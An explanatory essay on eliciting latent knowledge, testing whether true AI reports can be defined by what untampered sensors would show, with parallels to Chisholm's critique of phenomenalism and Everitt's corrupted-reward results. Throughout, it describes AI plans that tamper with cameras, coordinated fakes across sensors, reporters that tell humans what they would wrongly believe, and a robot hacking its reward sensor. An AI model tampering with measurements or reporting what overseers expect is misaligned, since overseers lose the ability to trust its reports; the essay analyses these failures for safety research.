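# Defining true AI reports by what untampered sensors would show: the problem of circularity

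## The diamond vault and the proposal to define truth by working sensors

Eliciting latent knowledge is the AI safety problem of training a model to report truthfully the information it carries about the world. A model that predicts the world well must carry a lot of this information, and some of it never appears in the model's ordinary output. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, gave the problem its name and its usual example, a vault with a diamond in it. They wrote for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research organisation.

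On one natural account, an AI's statement about a room is true just when working, untampered sensors would bear it out. The word "working" makes this account doubtful, because a camera works, roughly, when it shows what is there, which is what the account was meant to explain. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm pressed a similar objection in 1948 against phenomenalism, the view that a statement about physical objects means that one would have certain experiences under given conditions.

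### The vault

In this thought experiment, a building protects a single diamond. It has a camera and many locks, traps and other actuators, which combine in ways too complicated for a person to manage, so an AI operates them. The AI's central component is a *predictor*, which takes the camera's footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs the footage to expect if the system carries out those actions. People look at samples of predicted footage and judge how good each outcome looks, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. A search procedure then goes through many candidate plans and picks one whose predicted footage scores well. People only have to be able to tell a good outcome from a bad one on screen, without understanding the plan.

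The design fails at that last assumption. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) describes someone taping a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens and taking the stone. The vault in that example learns from rewards instead of searching over predictions, but it has the same fault. The predicted footage shows a diamond on a pedestal, the judges approve, and the plan scores as well as one that keeps the diamond safe. If the taped photograph is easier to arrange than a real defence, the search may well find it first. This can happen without any part of the system aiming to deceive anyone, because the search selects plans for their predicted footage.

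To forecast what the camera will show after someone covers the lens, the predictor has to take the covering into account. Its internal computation therefore contains information that would change the judges' minds if they had it. Christiano and his co-authors suggested trying to get that information out of the predictor.

### Two reporters that pass the same test

The *reporter* is a second output attached to the predictor. It draws on the same internal computation but answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The obvious way to train it is to have people answer questions about easy cases, in which a weak AI ran the vault and any tampering was crude enough for people to spot, and adjust the reporter until its answers match theirs. With luck, it will also answer correctly in the hard cases.

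Christiano and colleagues explain what could go wrong by supposing that both the predictor and the human reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows that show which variables depend on which, and each variable has a probability distribution given the variables it depends on. Some of the human's variables stand for familiar things, like where the diamond is. One possible reporter, the *direct translator*, works out the values of the human's variables from the predictor's variables and uses them to answer the question. Another, the *human simulator*, uses only the actions and the predicted footage, and gives the answer a person would reach from them.

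The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on the easy cases, because the human judges are right about those. They therefore get identical scores, and training does not favor either one. If the judges make a mistake, training favors the human simulator, because it copies the mistake while the direct translator loses marks for being correct. In the case of the taped lens, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

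Favouring the translator may not be enough, because the predictor's model of the world may have no ready counterpart to a human concept such as "diamond" or "camera". This problem is called *ontology mismatch*. The 2021 report gives a small, mild example. The human's model has one variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's model has a variable for every point (x, y, z) in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. The translator goes through the points, finds the diamond, and looks up which of the human's places contains it.

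In this example, the predictor's model still includes "diamond" as something that can occupy a point. If it had only atoms or fields, the translation would also need a rule for which arrangements count as a diamond, and that rule could be long. The paper is most concerned with messier cases, in which the predictor's internal variables are neither finer nor coarser versions of ours and a person might not recognise them as concepts at all. It concedes in a footnote that it has no precise way to specify what the translating functions should do, and no reason to be sure that such functions exist. Its informal picture is that the predictor's model and the human's model each correspond somehow to the same reality, and a good translation goes from one model to reality and from there to the other. But nobody has a way to write "reality" into a training procedure.

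### The sensor standard

Despite the mismatch, the predictor and humans have footage in common, because the predictor has to output it and the human model includes it. Christiano and colleagues raise this point as a problem. They consider letting people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, and note that such a model might drop familiar variables like "diamond" and "robber", leaving it unclear how anyone could label anything except the observations themselves. Someone might conclude that if observations are the only vocabulary the two sides share, the question should be defined in terms of observations.

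It can't be the actual observations, since those are what the tape corrupts. Nor will it do to ask about just any sensor that one might have installed. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* discusses ideas of roughly this sort, among them a model that takes a description of a hypothetical sensor and predicts its reading. The difficulty, as Alignment Research Center put it there, is that an AI which hunts for sensors and tampers with them would have found the hypothetical one too. The tampered reading might then be the correct answer to the question of what that sensor would have shown. To get the intended answer one has to stipulate that the sensor is in order, and the result is what this report calls the *sensor standard*. For the vault it comes to this:

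> The diamond is in the room if and only if working sensors would show it there.

Write D for "the diamond is in the room", W for "there are working, untampered sensors trained on the room" and S for "the sensors show a diamond there". The standard is then

D ↔ (W □→ S),

where ↔ means "if and only if" and □→ is the philosophers' sign for a counterfactual: if W were so, S would be so. Reading from right to left, a diamond that working sensors would show is really there. Reading from left to right, a diamond that is really there is one that working sensors would show, so the standard leaves no room for a diamond that good instruments would miss. And because the condition is counterfactual, the sensors need not exist. In the taped-lens case no working camera is pointed at the pedestal, but had there been one it would have shown an empty pedestal, and so the standard gives the verdict one wants.

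Almost anybody could accept that sentence as a true remark about good cameras, but as a definition it claims more. The right-hand side is supposed to tell us what the left-hand side means, so that someone who understood sensors and readings, but didn't yet understand what it is for a diamond to be in a room, could learn this from the definition.

### Who holds it

Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe the facts in question as "objective properties of the outside world" rather than defining them by what working sensors would show. They assume people already understand what it means for a camera to fail to show what is happening. Their informal tests for whether a model "knew" that its answer was wrong also distinguish a thing from its observable effects. One test is that the question concerns something out in the world. Another is that this thing has observable effects, which the human roughly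 understands, though other things may also influence the observations. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a later restatement of the problem, keeps the distinction between a diamond that actually remains in the vault and one that only appears to.

The closest things to a defence are two comments under Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the 2021 work. In one, Mark Xu, one of the work's three authors, explains what it would mean for an AI to answer as a human would if the human knew what was really going on. Intuitively, he writes, it means the answer the human would give if the sensors were working as intended. That is close to the biconditional in substance, but he offers it only as an intuitive explanation. In the same comment, he insists that whether there is a diamond depends on the state of the world, even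 if a fake diamond or nanobots filtering the view would leave a human unable to tell.

Ramana Kumar, another participant, gave observation a larger role. He doubted that any tampering could escape every experiment humans can understand. His intuition was that beliefs about which world we are in "need to cash out in anticipated experiences". He also could not see how the diamond's presence could be unambiguous if no set of observations would settle it, though he allowed that this might depend on which observations one counts. One commenter replied that it is easy to construct cases in which the diamond has plainly left the room and humans could do nothing to find out. Kumar was discussing observation in general and did not propose a definition in terms of working sensors.

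A detailed defence of the biconditional is hard to find in the discussion around the 2021 report, though someone may well have given one elsewhere. So far, people have suggested the position more than they have argued for it.

### Three jobs for a standard

What would one want the standard *for*? There are at least three jobs it might do, and they ask for different things.

The standard might say what a report means. When the reporter answers "yes" to "Is the diamond in the room?", we want to know what has to be the case for that answer to be true. Ontology mismatch makes this need pressing, and a good translator does not obviously remove it. *Is ELK enough?* discusses an AI that reuses its variable for the diamond inside a simulated world. In that case, even with a perfect translator, we have to ask a further question, such as whether someone has tampered with the sensors, before we can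 judge the plan. The worry is that a seemingly plain question about a diamond involves more than anyone has spelled out. A standard that says what a report means has to explain the question in terms that someone could understand without already knowing what it is for the diamond to be there.

A more modest use of untampered sensors is to label training data. This requires correct answers for enough cases, including some where the ordinary footage misleads, so that training rewards the direct translator over the human simulator. It doesn't require anyone to learn what "diamond" means from the sensors. A second, concealed camera could supply the answers if the people doing the labelling had good reason to trust it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies questions about latent variables, features of the world that the questioner cannot observe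 directly. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of how an agent's decisions and the variables around it affect one another. The paper finds that developers can, under certain circumstances, give an agent an incentive to answer honestly by providing correct feedback in training. But it also finds that a natural way for the agent to generalise is to give answers that humans would evaluate as true.

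*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses a standard similar to the sensor standard in this second role. Its method trains a language model under oversight that ranges from poor to good, and includes the quality of the oversight in the input. In deployment, it aims at the model's own latent idea of an "ideal" evaluator, which relates to actual evaluators much as a working sensor relates to actual sensors. The method uses this ideal as a training target and does not define truth by it.

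The last job is to check whether a finished reporter can be relied on, given a vault and a set of past answers. This requires only that the sensors were sound in the cases the inspector examines, and that those cases resemble the ones that matter. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) studies a narrow form of this problem, which is to distinguish real positives, where the measurements look good because the outcome is good, from fake positives, where the AI has tampered with the measurements. The paper suggests that this is easier than eliciting arbitrary knowledge, partly because failed attempts at tampering may leave evidence behind, but calls that view "quite speculative". The task does not require defining the outcome as whatever the measurements show, and would make little sense under that definition.

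### Circle and regress

Two similar-sounding objections to the sensor standard are that it is circular and that it leads to an infinite regress.

A *definitional circle* is a definition whose defining words can be explained only by the word being defined. Suppose a "working" camera is defined as one that shows a diamond exactly when there is a diamond in the room. The standard then becomes "there is a diamond in the room if and only if a camera that shows a diamond exactly when there is one in the room would show one." This is true, but it would be equally true of any other object, and a person who didn't know what it was for a diamond to be in a room couldn't learn it from this sentence. The definition is circular only if "working" can't be explained without mentioning the diamond.

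A *regress* is a series of sensors in which each is certified by the next, whose soundness is equally in question. A guard doubts the camera on the pedestal, so she installs a second camera to film the first, and then she doubts the second. At every step she understands what she is asking, and she could learn something new from each camera, but she has no reason to stop adding them. A sensor she trusts on other grounds, such as one she built herself and has not let out of her sight, would give her a reason to stop.

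That remedy does not solve the circle. A guard may have complete and justified confidence in all her cameras and still be unable to define "working" without mentioning the diamond. Conversely, a flawless definition would not tell her whether the camera in front of her meets it. The circle concerns what words mean, so it mainly threatens the standard's first job, saying what a report means. The regress concerns what anyone has reason to believe, so it threatens the standard wherever somebody has to rely on an actual reading, as in labelling and checking.

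Christiano and colleagues mention setting up many cameras in the vault to watch one another, so that an intruder would find it hard to tamper with all of them at once. Camera A provides evidence that camera B is working, and B provides the same evidence about A. This looks circular, but it belongs with the regress because the cameras are evidence for one another and no word is defined by another. Coordinated tampering defeats the arrangement by making several sensors wrong in the same way, so that they still agree. A guard fooled by this has a false belief about the diamond, which she could not have if she did not know what the words meant.

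## Chisholm's objection and how it applies to sensors

In the 1940s philosophers argued over phenomenalism, which resembles the sensor standard but uses a person's own sensations in place of cameras. The encyclopedia article *Phenomenalism* dates the theory's greatest popularity to about 1930 to 1950, when its supporters held that every statement about a material object could be translated into a set of statements about experience. "There is a book in the next room" would become something like "if you went next door, you would have such-and-such sensations of colour and shape." The "if" covers objects that nobody is looking at, and the sensor standard is counterfactual for the same reason.

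### Lewis and the doorknob

C. I. Lewis, a philosopher at Harvard, worked out a detailed version in his book *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis* sets out his view. A statement about a physical object entails an indefinitely large set of conditionals about experience, and the set entails the statement in return. With the letters slightly changed, each conditional has the form

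(C & A) → (h)E.

C is a sensory cue, A is the experience of doing something, and E is the experience to expect next. The sign (h) means "in all probability", and the arrow stands for a connection that would hold even if C and A never occurred. For example, one of the conditionals for the statement "there is a doorknob in front of me" is that if I seemed to see a doorknob and seemed to reach out and grasp it, I would probably seem to feel something hard and round.

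Lewis used "seem" in his conditionals to avoid explaining one physical statement by means of others. "I reach out" describes moving an arm, which is a physical object. "I seem to reach out" reports only how things appear to me, and I can be sure of it even if I am dreaming. He thought his view left doorknobs and the rest of the material world fully real, rather than existing only in the mind, because the conditionals can be true when nobody is around to have the experiences.

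### Chisholm's argument

Roderick Chisholm had written his doctorate under Lewis. His paper "The Problem of Empiricism" (1948) relies on the fact that if P entails T, then P together with any further statement Q also entails T. P entails T when there is no possible case in which P is true and T is false. Adding Q cannot create such a case, because every case in which P and Q are both true is a case in which P is true.

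1. Suppose that P, "there is a doorknob in front of me", entails T, "if I seemed to see a doorknob and seemed to reach for it, I would probably seem to feel something hard and round".
2. Then P together with any further statement Q entails T as well.
3. Let Q be "my fingers are permanently numb". People with numb fingers can have doorknobs in front of them, so P and Q can be true together.
4. When they are, T can be false. The person seems to see the knob, seems to reach for it, and can expect to feel nothing.
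5. So P and Q together do not entail T, and by step 2 neither does P alone.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm* gives the same argument using colours. "This is red" does not by itself entail "redness will appear". The entailment holds if we add that conditions are normal and that red things look red in normal conditions. But we can just as consistently add that the only abnormal condition is blue lighting and that red things don't look red in blue light, and then it follows that redness will not appear. What someone experiences depends on the conditions as much as on the object, which philosophers call perceptual relativity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Perception* gives the everyday example of a bucket of lukewarm water that feels different to a hand used to hot water than to a hand used to cold.

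Chisholm concluded that for any physical statement and any conditional about experience, some condition of perception Q will let the statement be true and the conditional false. Two examples don't prove this, but they put the burden on the phenomenalist to produce a conditional that no such Q makes false, and it is hard to think what it could be.

The argument applies only to the step from object to experience, but that is enough to defeat the translation, which has to hold in both directions. The step from experience to object also has problems. *Phenomenalism* gives the example of a box made to look and feel like a book, so that all the bookish experiences occur and there is no book. The photograph taped over the vault's camera is the same kind of trick.

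### Why "under normal conditions" does not help

A phenomenalist will want to add "under normal conditions" to the conditional, meaning that the light is white, nothing is in the way, and the observer is awake and has feeling in her fingers. Numb fingers are then no longer a counterexample. But lamps, obstacles and nerves are physical things, so the translation of one physical statement now contains several more, each of which also needs translating. For example, "the light is white" would have to become a conditional about how things would look, and that conditional would need normal conditions too.

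Defining normal conditions as those in which red things look red does not avoid the problem. The conditional then becomes "if this is red, it will look red whenever red things look red". This is trivially true, so no one could learn from it what red is.

Lewis tried to put the conditions into the experience itself. The cue C would include that it looks like daylight, rather than that it is daylight, and that the observer feels clear-headed, rather than that the observer is sober. A. J. Ayer, another phenomenalist, had a similar idea of replacing "if you go to the next room" with a description of how the inside of the room looks, without mentioning the room itself. These additions make counterexamples harder to construct but don't rule them out. A lamp's light could look like daylight on everything except red things, and a drug could numb the fingers while leaving the head feeling clear. Whatever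 appearances one adds to C, some physical condition could preserve them all and still break the link to E, as good tampering does with a camera feed.

### The replies

Lewis's reply, *Professor Chisholm and empiricism* (1948), appeared in the same issue of the *Journal of Philosophy* as Chisholm's paper. It begins on page 517, the page on which Chisholm's paper ends, according to the bibliography in Philosophie.ch's *Roderick M. Chisholm*. The reply relies heavily on the words "in all probability", which Chisholm had left out when he stated the argument.

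Lewis objected that step 2 fails for statements about probability. About conditional probability he was right. A hard, round feeling can be very likely given a doorknob, the cue and the reaching, and very unlikely given all of these plus numb fingers:

Prob(E given P, C, A) is high, and Prob(E given P, Q, C, A) is low.

The two are consistent. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Lewis points out, he had claimed something else in 1946, that P *entails* a conditional which does not itself contain P. If entailment means that there is no possible case of P without T, then step 2 holds for every T, including one with "probably" in it. So it still matters whether somebody could stand before a doorknob in a state where reaching for it would probably produce no feeling, and it seems that somebody could.

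Lewis could have dropped the entailment and kept only the relative probabilities. But then the meaning of "there is a doorknob" would include the low probability given numb fingers as well as the high one. Since "my fingers are numb" is a physical statement, the translation would again contain physical terms.

Lewis also discussed the numb-finger cases in more detail, and his reply there was better. Sometimes the person can feel the numbness, for instance as tingling. The experience then already contains a warning, and "with tingling fingers I would probably feel nothing" is consistent with "I would probably feel something" when nothing has been said about tingling. If the numbness is recent and gives no sign, everything the person remembers still supports expecting a hard, round feeling. Lewis holds that probability is always relative to somebody's evidence, so the conditional stays true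 and one failed prediction does not refute it.

That leaves a person whose fingers have always been numb without any sign of it, and whose memories would not support the expectation. For this case the encyclopedia draws on Roderick Firth, another of Lewis's doctoral students, who wrote on the question in 1950. In the argument it takes from him, the expectation of something hard and round is part of what we mean by "doorknob", so what a person with such a strange history would expect may be irrelevant to what our statement entails.

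This defence may save the conditionals, but they are now about what someone's past experience makes it reasonable to expect, which can differ from what would actually happen.

Some encyclopedias credit the objection from perceptual relativity to Firth, citing his two-part 1950 article, "Radical Empiricism and Perceptual Relativity". But Chisholm's paper came out two years earlier, and Firth's suggestion helped Lewis. The example attributed to Firth is white wallpaper that looks red under red light. A reader's comment on New World Encyclopedia traces it to the appendix on phenomenalism in Chisholm's book *Perceiving* (1957). The comment is anonymous and therefore weak evidence, but it fits the rest of the record. The wallpaper example also makes a slightly different point from the 1948 paper, which argued that the object does not determine what the experience will be. White paper in red light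 looks the same as red paper in white light, so the example shows that experience does not determine what the surroundings are.

W. V. Quine accepted Chisholm's problem but concluded that statements about physical objects have consequences for experience only as a group. "There is a doorknob here", together with statements about my hand and my nerves, implies that I will feel something. If I don't, logic alone doesn't determine which statement to give up. Lewis had already rejected such a view in his reply to Chisholm. He wrote that his own kind of empiricism would be "altogether indefensible" if Chisholm was right that objective statements have no consequences for experience without further premises about the conditions of perception, and he thought only scepticism would be left.

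Lewis was probably too pessimistic. Cameras fit Quine's view well. Together, "the diamond is on the pedestal", "the lens is clear" and "the cable is intact" predict a certain image, and people rely on such predictions all the time. One has to give up defining the first statement by images alone, though one might still try to define several of the terms together. Chisholm gave up on translation and held that a spontaneous perceptual belief, such as that one is seeing a doorknob, has some justification in its own right.

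Phenomenalism still has defenders. Pelczar (2019), in *Defending Phenomenalism*, holds that physical things are a certain kind of possibility for experience, and wants philosophers to take this view as seriously as dualism and materialism. This is a claim about what things are, and it does not obviously require translating any sentence about them into sentences about experience. Even if Chisholm is right that no single statement about a doorknob entails any single conditional, his argument does not rule out that all the physical facts together (about doorknobs, fingers and lamps) depend on all the facts about possible experience.

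A supporter of sensors could make the parallel claim that any two physically different worlds would produce different readings on some possible instrument. That may be true, but it would not let anybody work out what is in a particular room from a particular instrument's reading, and a reporter has to answer questions about particular rooms.

### The same argument in the vault

In the vault version of Chisholm's argument, the diamond replaces the doorknob and a camera replaces the hand. Without the word "working", the claim is that if the diamond is on the pedestal, a camera pointed at it would show a diamond. Let Q be "someone has taped a photograph of an empty pedestal over the lens". If Q is true, the screen shows an empty pedestal even though the diamond is there and the camera is pointed at it. So the diamond's presence does not entail the reading. The reading does not entail the diamond's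 presence either, because someone could tape a photograph of the diamond over the lens after a theft.

The word "working" excludes both tricks, just as "under normal conditions" excluded the numb fingers and the blue light. It also has to exclude every other trick, including those no person has thought of, some of which a powerful search over plans may well find.

The other half of the condition, that the sensors *show a diamond*, can also make the definition circular. A camera produces an array of pixels, and to call the array a picture of a diamond is to say that it looks as a diamond would look. *Phenomenalism* criticises phenomenalists who describe sensations as "booklike", and compares this to explaining that the French word *cheval* means an animal of a cheval-like nature. For cameras, one can avoid the circularity by letting "shows a diamond" mean that a person who watched the footage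 would say there was a diamond in it. But a good glass copy would get the same response, even if the camera worked perfectly. So the standard needs instruments that can distinguish diamond from glass, and somebody has to specify them without just calling them "the ones that get it right".

### If "working" means "accurate"

The definitional circle came from defining a working sensor as an accurate one. In the notation of the standard (D for the diamond, S for the reading, W for working sensors), that definition makes W the claim that S ↔ D. The standard was

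D ↔ (W □→ S).

In any situation where W holds, S and D are both true or both false. So "if W held, S would be true" amounts to "if W held, D would be true", and the standard becomes

D ↔ (W □→ D).

The sensor's reading no longer appears in the formula, which is now that the diamond is in the room if and only if it would be there if there were an accurate sensor. Most people will assume that having an accurate sensor wouldn't change whether the diamond is there. The formula then reduces to D ↔ D, which is true whatever D stands for.

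Without that assumption, the standard can be false. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond and a faked feed still shows it on the pedestal. The feed and the facts could have agreed in two ways.

| Situation | Diamond on pedestal? | Diamond on screen? | Reading matches fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As things are | No | Yes | No |
| The feed is genuine | No | No | Yes |
| The diamond is back | Yes | Yes | Yes |

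On the usual account of counterfactuals, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis (a different Lewis), "if W were so, S would be so" is true when, among the situations where W holds, S holds in those most like the actual one. The result therefore depends on which of the last two rows is closer to the actual situation. Suppose the fake runs through every controller in the building, while the thief is still standing next to the pedestal with the diamond in her hand. Putting the diamond back is then a much smaller change than removing the fake, so in the nearest situation where reading and fact agree, the screen shows a diamond. The standard therefore implies that the diamond is on the pedestal when it is actually in the thief's hand.

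In other versions of the story, the genuine feed is nearer and the verdict is right, but only because the hack happened to be easier to undo than the theft, which has nothing to do with where the diamond is. The standard also creates the wrong incentive, because the more thoroughly an AI builds its fake into the surroundings, the more likely the fake is to pass.

Philosophers call this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy. It means defining something by a conditional whose "if" clause, if it were true, would change the thing being defined. If we add that the diamond must stay where it actually is, the definition gives the right answers, but only because it now refers to the diamond's actual location.

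A physical description of a working camera mostly avoids the problem, since cleaning a lens does not bring back a stolen diamond. But if a working camera had been there last night, the thief might have stayed away, and the diamond would still be on the pedestal. The definition therefore has to imagine a sensor that is introduced only when the question is asked and that disturbs nothing.

### Trying the probability reply on a camera

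Lewis's reply suggests a way to avoid the word "working". Perhaps a report that the diamond is there is true if and only if a camera would *in all probability* show it. An occasional strip of tape would then not refute the definition.

To test this, suppose there are 1,000 candidate plans for running the vault. In 10 of them, someone tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens and takes the stone. In the other 990, the lens is clear. The vault is hard to defend, so only 10 of these 990 plans keep the diamond safe, and the other 980 lose it in full view of the camera. The screen matches the facts in 990 of the 1,000 cases, so "In all probability the camera is right" is true.

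Now the search keeps only the plans whose predicted footage shows a diamond. There are 20 of these, the 10 that protect the diamond and the 10 with tape on the lens, so

Prob(tape) = 10/1,000 = 1%, but Prob(tape given a diamond on screen) = 10/20 = 50%.

Among the plans that anyone would carry out, the camera is right half the time, because the search has discarded the 980 plans in which the camera correctly showed a loss. Tampering is no more frequent than before.

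"The diamond is in the room" means the same thing for the 1,000 plans as for the 20, but "in all probability the camera is right" is true of the 1,000 and false of the 20. A definition that relies on this probability therefore has to specify which group of cases determines it. The natural choice would be a group in which the cameras mostly work, but then the definition would again depend on the idea of a working camera.

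Lewis could answer, as he did about the recent and unnoticed numbness, that probability is relative to evidence. People who have watched this camera for years and found it right 99 times in 100 have good reason to expect a diamond where they see one, whether or not the tape is there. This is a fair account of what they can reasonably believe, but it would be a very bad standard for the reporter. It would reward the human simulator, which answers whatever a person would conclude from the record. The direct translator would count as wrong for answering that the diamond is gone, because that answer goes against the evidence people have.

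Lewis's point about tingling fingers carries over better to sensors. If the tape leaves a visible edge or a flicker, the footage itself shows signs of tampering, so a careful observer will not expect a diamond. This does not help with tampering that leaves no trace on the footage.

### What a sensor standard may assume

Chisholm's argument worked against Lewis because a phenomenalist wants to explain all physical talk in terms of experience, so any finger, lamp or nerve mentioned in an "if" clause must be explained that way too. The sensor standard can be much less ambitious. It explains one claim, about a diamond, and can use other physical terms to do so. Someone can say that the lens is clear, the lights are on and the cable runs unbroken to the screen without mentioning a diamond. Her list may well be incomplete, but that does not make it circular. Chisholm's argument as it stands therefore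 does not defeat the sensor standard.

The standard does fail if "working" means "accurate", for the reasons above. A similar problem arises with questions about tampering itself, such as "Has anyone tampered with this camera?" Under the standard, the answer "no" is true just when working, untampered sensors would show that nobody has. If this camera is one of those sensors, we have to imagine it untampered, and the sensors would then show that it is. The answer is therefore "no" for every camera, even one with tape over its lens. If the sensors are all different ones, we still have to explain "untampered", which is the word we were asking about. Such questions are likely to come up, since a person who suspects a faked feed will ask them before anything else.

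Ontology mismatch causes a different difficulty. Being free to use physical words is useful when everyone concerned understands them. A guard and an engineer both know what a lens is, but the predictor may have no variable for lenses or cables. All of them share the footage, but nobody can tell from the footage alone whether the camera works. To use the standard in training, someone would have to identify, in the predictor's own variables, the situations in which a camera works, which is the same sort of translation problem as finding the diamond. The standard is then closer to Lewis's position than it first appears, because it permits one vocabulary but needs a word from outside it.

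The translation might still be worth attempting. One account of a working camera would cover questions about diamonds, robbers and fires, whereas a direct translation needs a separate rule for each. The people who built the camera also have its blueprints. These advantages might make "working camera" easier to locate inside a predictor than "diamond", but that is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between predictors.

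## Adding more sensors or sending someone to look

One might hope to avoid the word "working", which has caused most of the trouble so far, by using many sensors. Under this definition, the diamond is in the room if and only if most of a large and varied set of instruments would show it there. Nobody has to define what it means for any one instrument to work, because the majority reading overrides a faulty one.

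### Why several instruments are better than one

Independent instruments rarely fail alike. Suppose each camera in the vault shows the wrong thing 5% of the time, and one camera's failures have nothing to do with another's. Three cameras are then all wrong with probability

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125,

which is 0.0125%, or one case in 8,000. If the guards go by the majority, they go wrong only when at least two of the three cameras do, which happens in 0.725% of cases.

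Even these figures are pessimistic, because they count any set of failures as a deception. Ordinary faults don't usually make different cameras show the same wrong picture. If one camera goes black while another freezes on an image from last Tuesday, a guard will know that something is wrong, even if she can't tell what is on the pedestal.

Using different kinds of sensors also helps, because a photograph over the camera lens has no effect on a scale under the pedestal. A glass copy of the right weight would get past both the camera and the scale, but a heat probe would expose it because glass conducts heat much worse than diamond. If ten cameras also film one another in a ring, a thief has to cover all ten at once or fake footage that shows the others untouched. Most people would feel safe from a human thief with much less than this, and they would probably be right.

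### When one cause defeats all the cameras

The multiplication assumed that the failures were independent, which coordinated tampering makes false. Suppose that in 1% of cases someone feeds every screen the same false picture, and that in the other 99% the cameras fail independently, each 5% of the time. The chance that all n cameras are wrong is now

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05ⁿ.

| Cameras | All wrong, independent faults only | All wrong, with 1% coordinated tampering |
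|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.95% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.2475% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.0124% |
| 10 | under a billionth of 1% | 1.0000% |

Adding cameras never brings the risk below 1%, because the 0.01 does not depend on n. The third camera removes almost a quarter of a percentage point, but all later cameras together remove only about a hundredth of a point.

The 1% need not stay fixed, since each new instrument may make a coordinated fake harder to arrange. Whether it does depends on how separate the instruments are. If twenty cameras all send their footage to one recorder, a thief has to alter only the recorder, so the twentieth camera doesn't hinder her. If each camera has its own cable, power supply and guard, the twentieth may make the footage noticeably harder to fake. So it makes sense to spend money on keeping the instruments separate as well as on buying more of them. But then the separation,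 rather than the number of instruments, lowers the 1%, and the guards can't tell from the screens whether the instruments are separate.

The vault's own search makes the problem worse because it keeps only plans in which every screen shows a diamond. With three cameras, it rejects any plan that fools only two, so any theft that gets through has fooled all three.

### Two vaults with the same readings

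Even a very small risk of coordinated tampering matters if the sensors are supposed to define the fact. A vault with the diamond inside and sound sensors could produce exactly the same readings as a vault where the diamond is missing and someone has faked every sensor.

Any rule that goes from readings to a verdict returns the same verdict for both vaults, because their readings are the same. But the diamond is in only one vault, so the rule is wrong about one of them. This holds whether the rule is a majority vote or a neural network that studies ten years of footage for inconsistencies between cameras. Adding another sensor doesn't help, because one can describe a new pair of vaults in which the forger has faked that sensor's readings too.

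People may still be able to know where the diamond is. A vault with genuine readings may be vastly more probable than one with forged readings, and people may have excellent reasons to think so. But a definition is supposed to say what the words mean, so it has to be right about every possible case, however improbable. Chisholm's argument against Lewis likewise needed only the possibility that someone's fingers were numb.

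Even if every instrument in the forged vault shows a diamond on the pedestal, the stolen diamond is somewhere else, say in a hotel room in Lisbon, where other instruments would show it, and one stone can't be in both places. A defender could still deny that the forged vault is possible by holding that a diamond's being on the pedestal is nothing more than every instrument showing it there. She could add the Lisbon instruments to her set and suppose that someone has faked those as well. If she keeps extending the set this way, her claim will cover every reading that anyone could ever take anywhere. That is close to Pelczar's kind of phenomenalism, and a guard can't use it to find out what is in her vault.

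### What Everitt and colleagues proved

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a mathematical version of this argument and worked out when cross-checking does succeed. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act in ways that get it more numerical reward. The paper covers agents whose observed rewards may differ from the true ones, such as a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

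In their model, each state s of the world has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1. A corruption function C turns the true reward into the observed one:

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

In the shower, C_s turns every true reward into 1. In a state without corruption it leaves the reward as it is.

They measure an agent's performance by its *regret*, which is how much less true reward it collects than the best policy for the world it is in. Their impossibility theorem shows that if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

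The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, where the true reward of every state is 1 − Ṙ(s) instead of Ṙ(s). The mirror world's corruption function first undoes this reversal, so the observed rewards are the same in both. An agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t. If it collects 80 over 100 steps in one world, it collects 20 in the mirror world, and any improvement in one is a loss in the other. The robot can suspect that the shower reward is false, but its observations are also consistent with the reward for baking cakes being false and its owner wanting it in the shower.

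The two vaults already showed that no rule based on readings is always correct. The theorem also shows that the errors can be serious, even for an agent that allows for corruption and reasons about it as well as possible.

A positive result requires a limit on corruption. Everitt and colleagues divide the states into safe ones, if there are any, and risky ones, and assume that at most q of the risky states are corrupt. This assumption is not enough by itself, because when q is 2 or more, they can construct worlds in which an agent does almost as badly as possible, even if it treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward. With ten risky states, it loses 0.9 per step in the long run, out of a possible 1. In these worlds, the agent can observe a state's reward only while it is in that state, so no other observation can contradict an inflated reading.

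The remedy is to let the agent observe the reward of one state from another, as when the robot asks somebody in the kitchen whether it should be in the shower. If the agent can travel between any two states, it can learn the whole true reward function in a finite expected time, provided that each state's reward meets at least one of these conditions:

- the agent can observe it from a safe state;
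- the agent can observe it from more than 2q states.

In a safe state, the majority of observers are correct, because there are more than 2q of them and at most q can be wrong. In the vault, each camera counts as one observer of the pedestal. Three cameras are enough if at most one can be wrong, five if two can be wrong, and 21 if ten can be wrong.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In one of the paper's examples, there are only two observers, at most one is corrupt, and they agree. Any other answer would require both to be wrong, so the agent can accept theirs. In general, q + 1 observers are enough if they all agree, and 2q + 1 are enough even if they don't.

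### What the bound assumes

Knowing that at most q sensors are wrong requires much less information than knowing which ones are wrong. Each of five cameras can be right or wrong, which gives 32 possible combinations. If at most two are wrong, 16 combinations remain possible. The guards can find the truth without knowing which of the 16 is the actual one, which is an improvement on having to certify each camera.

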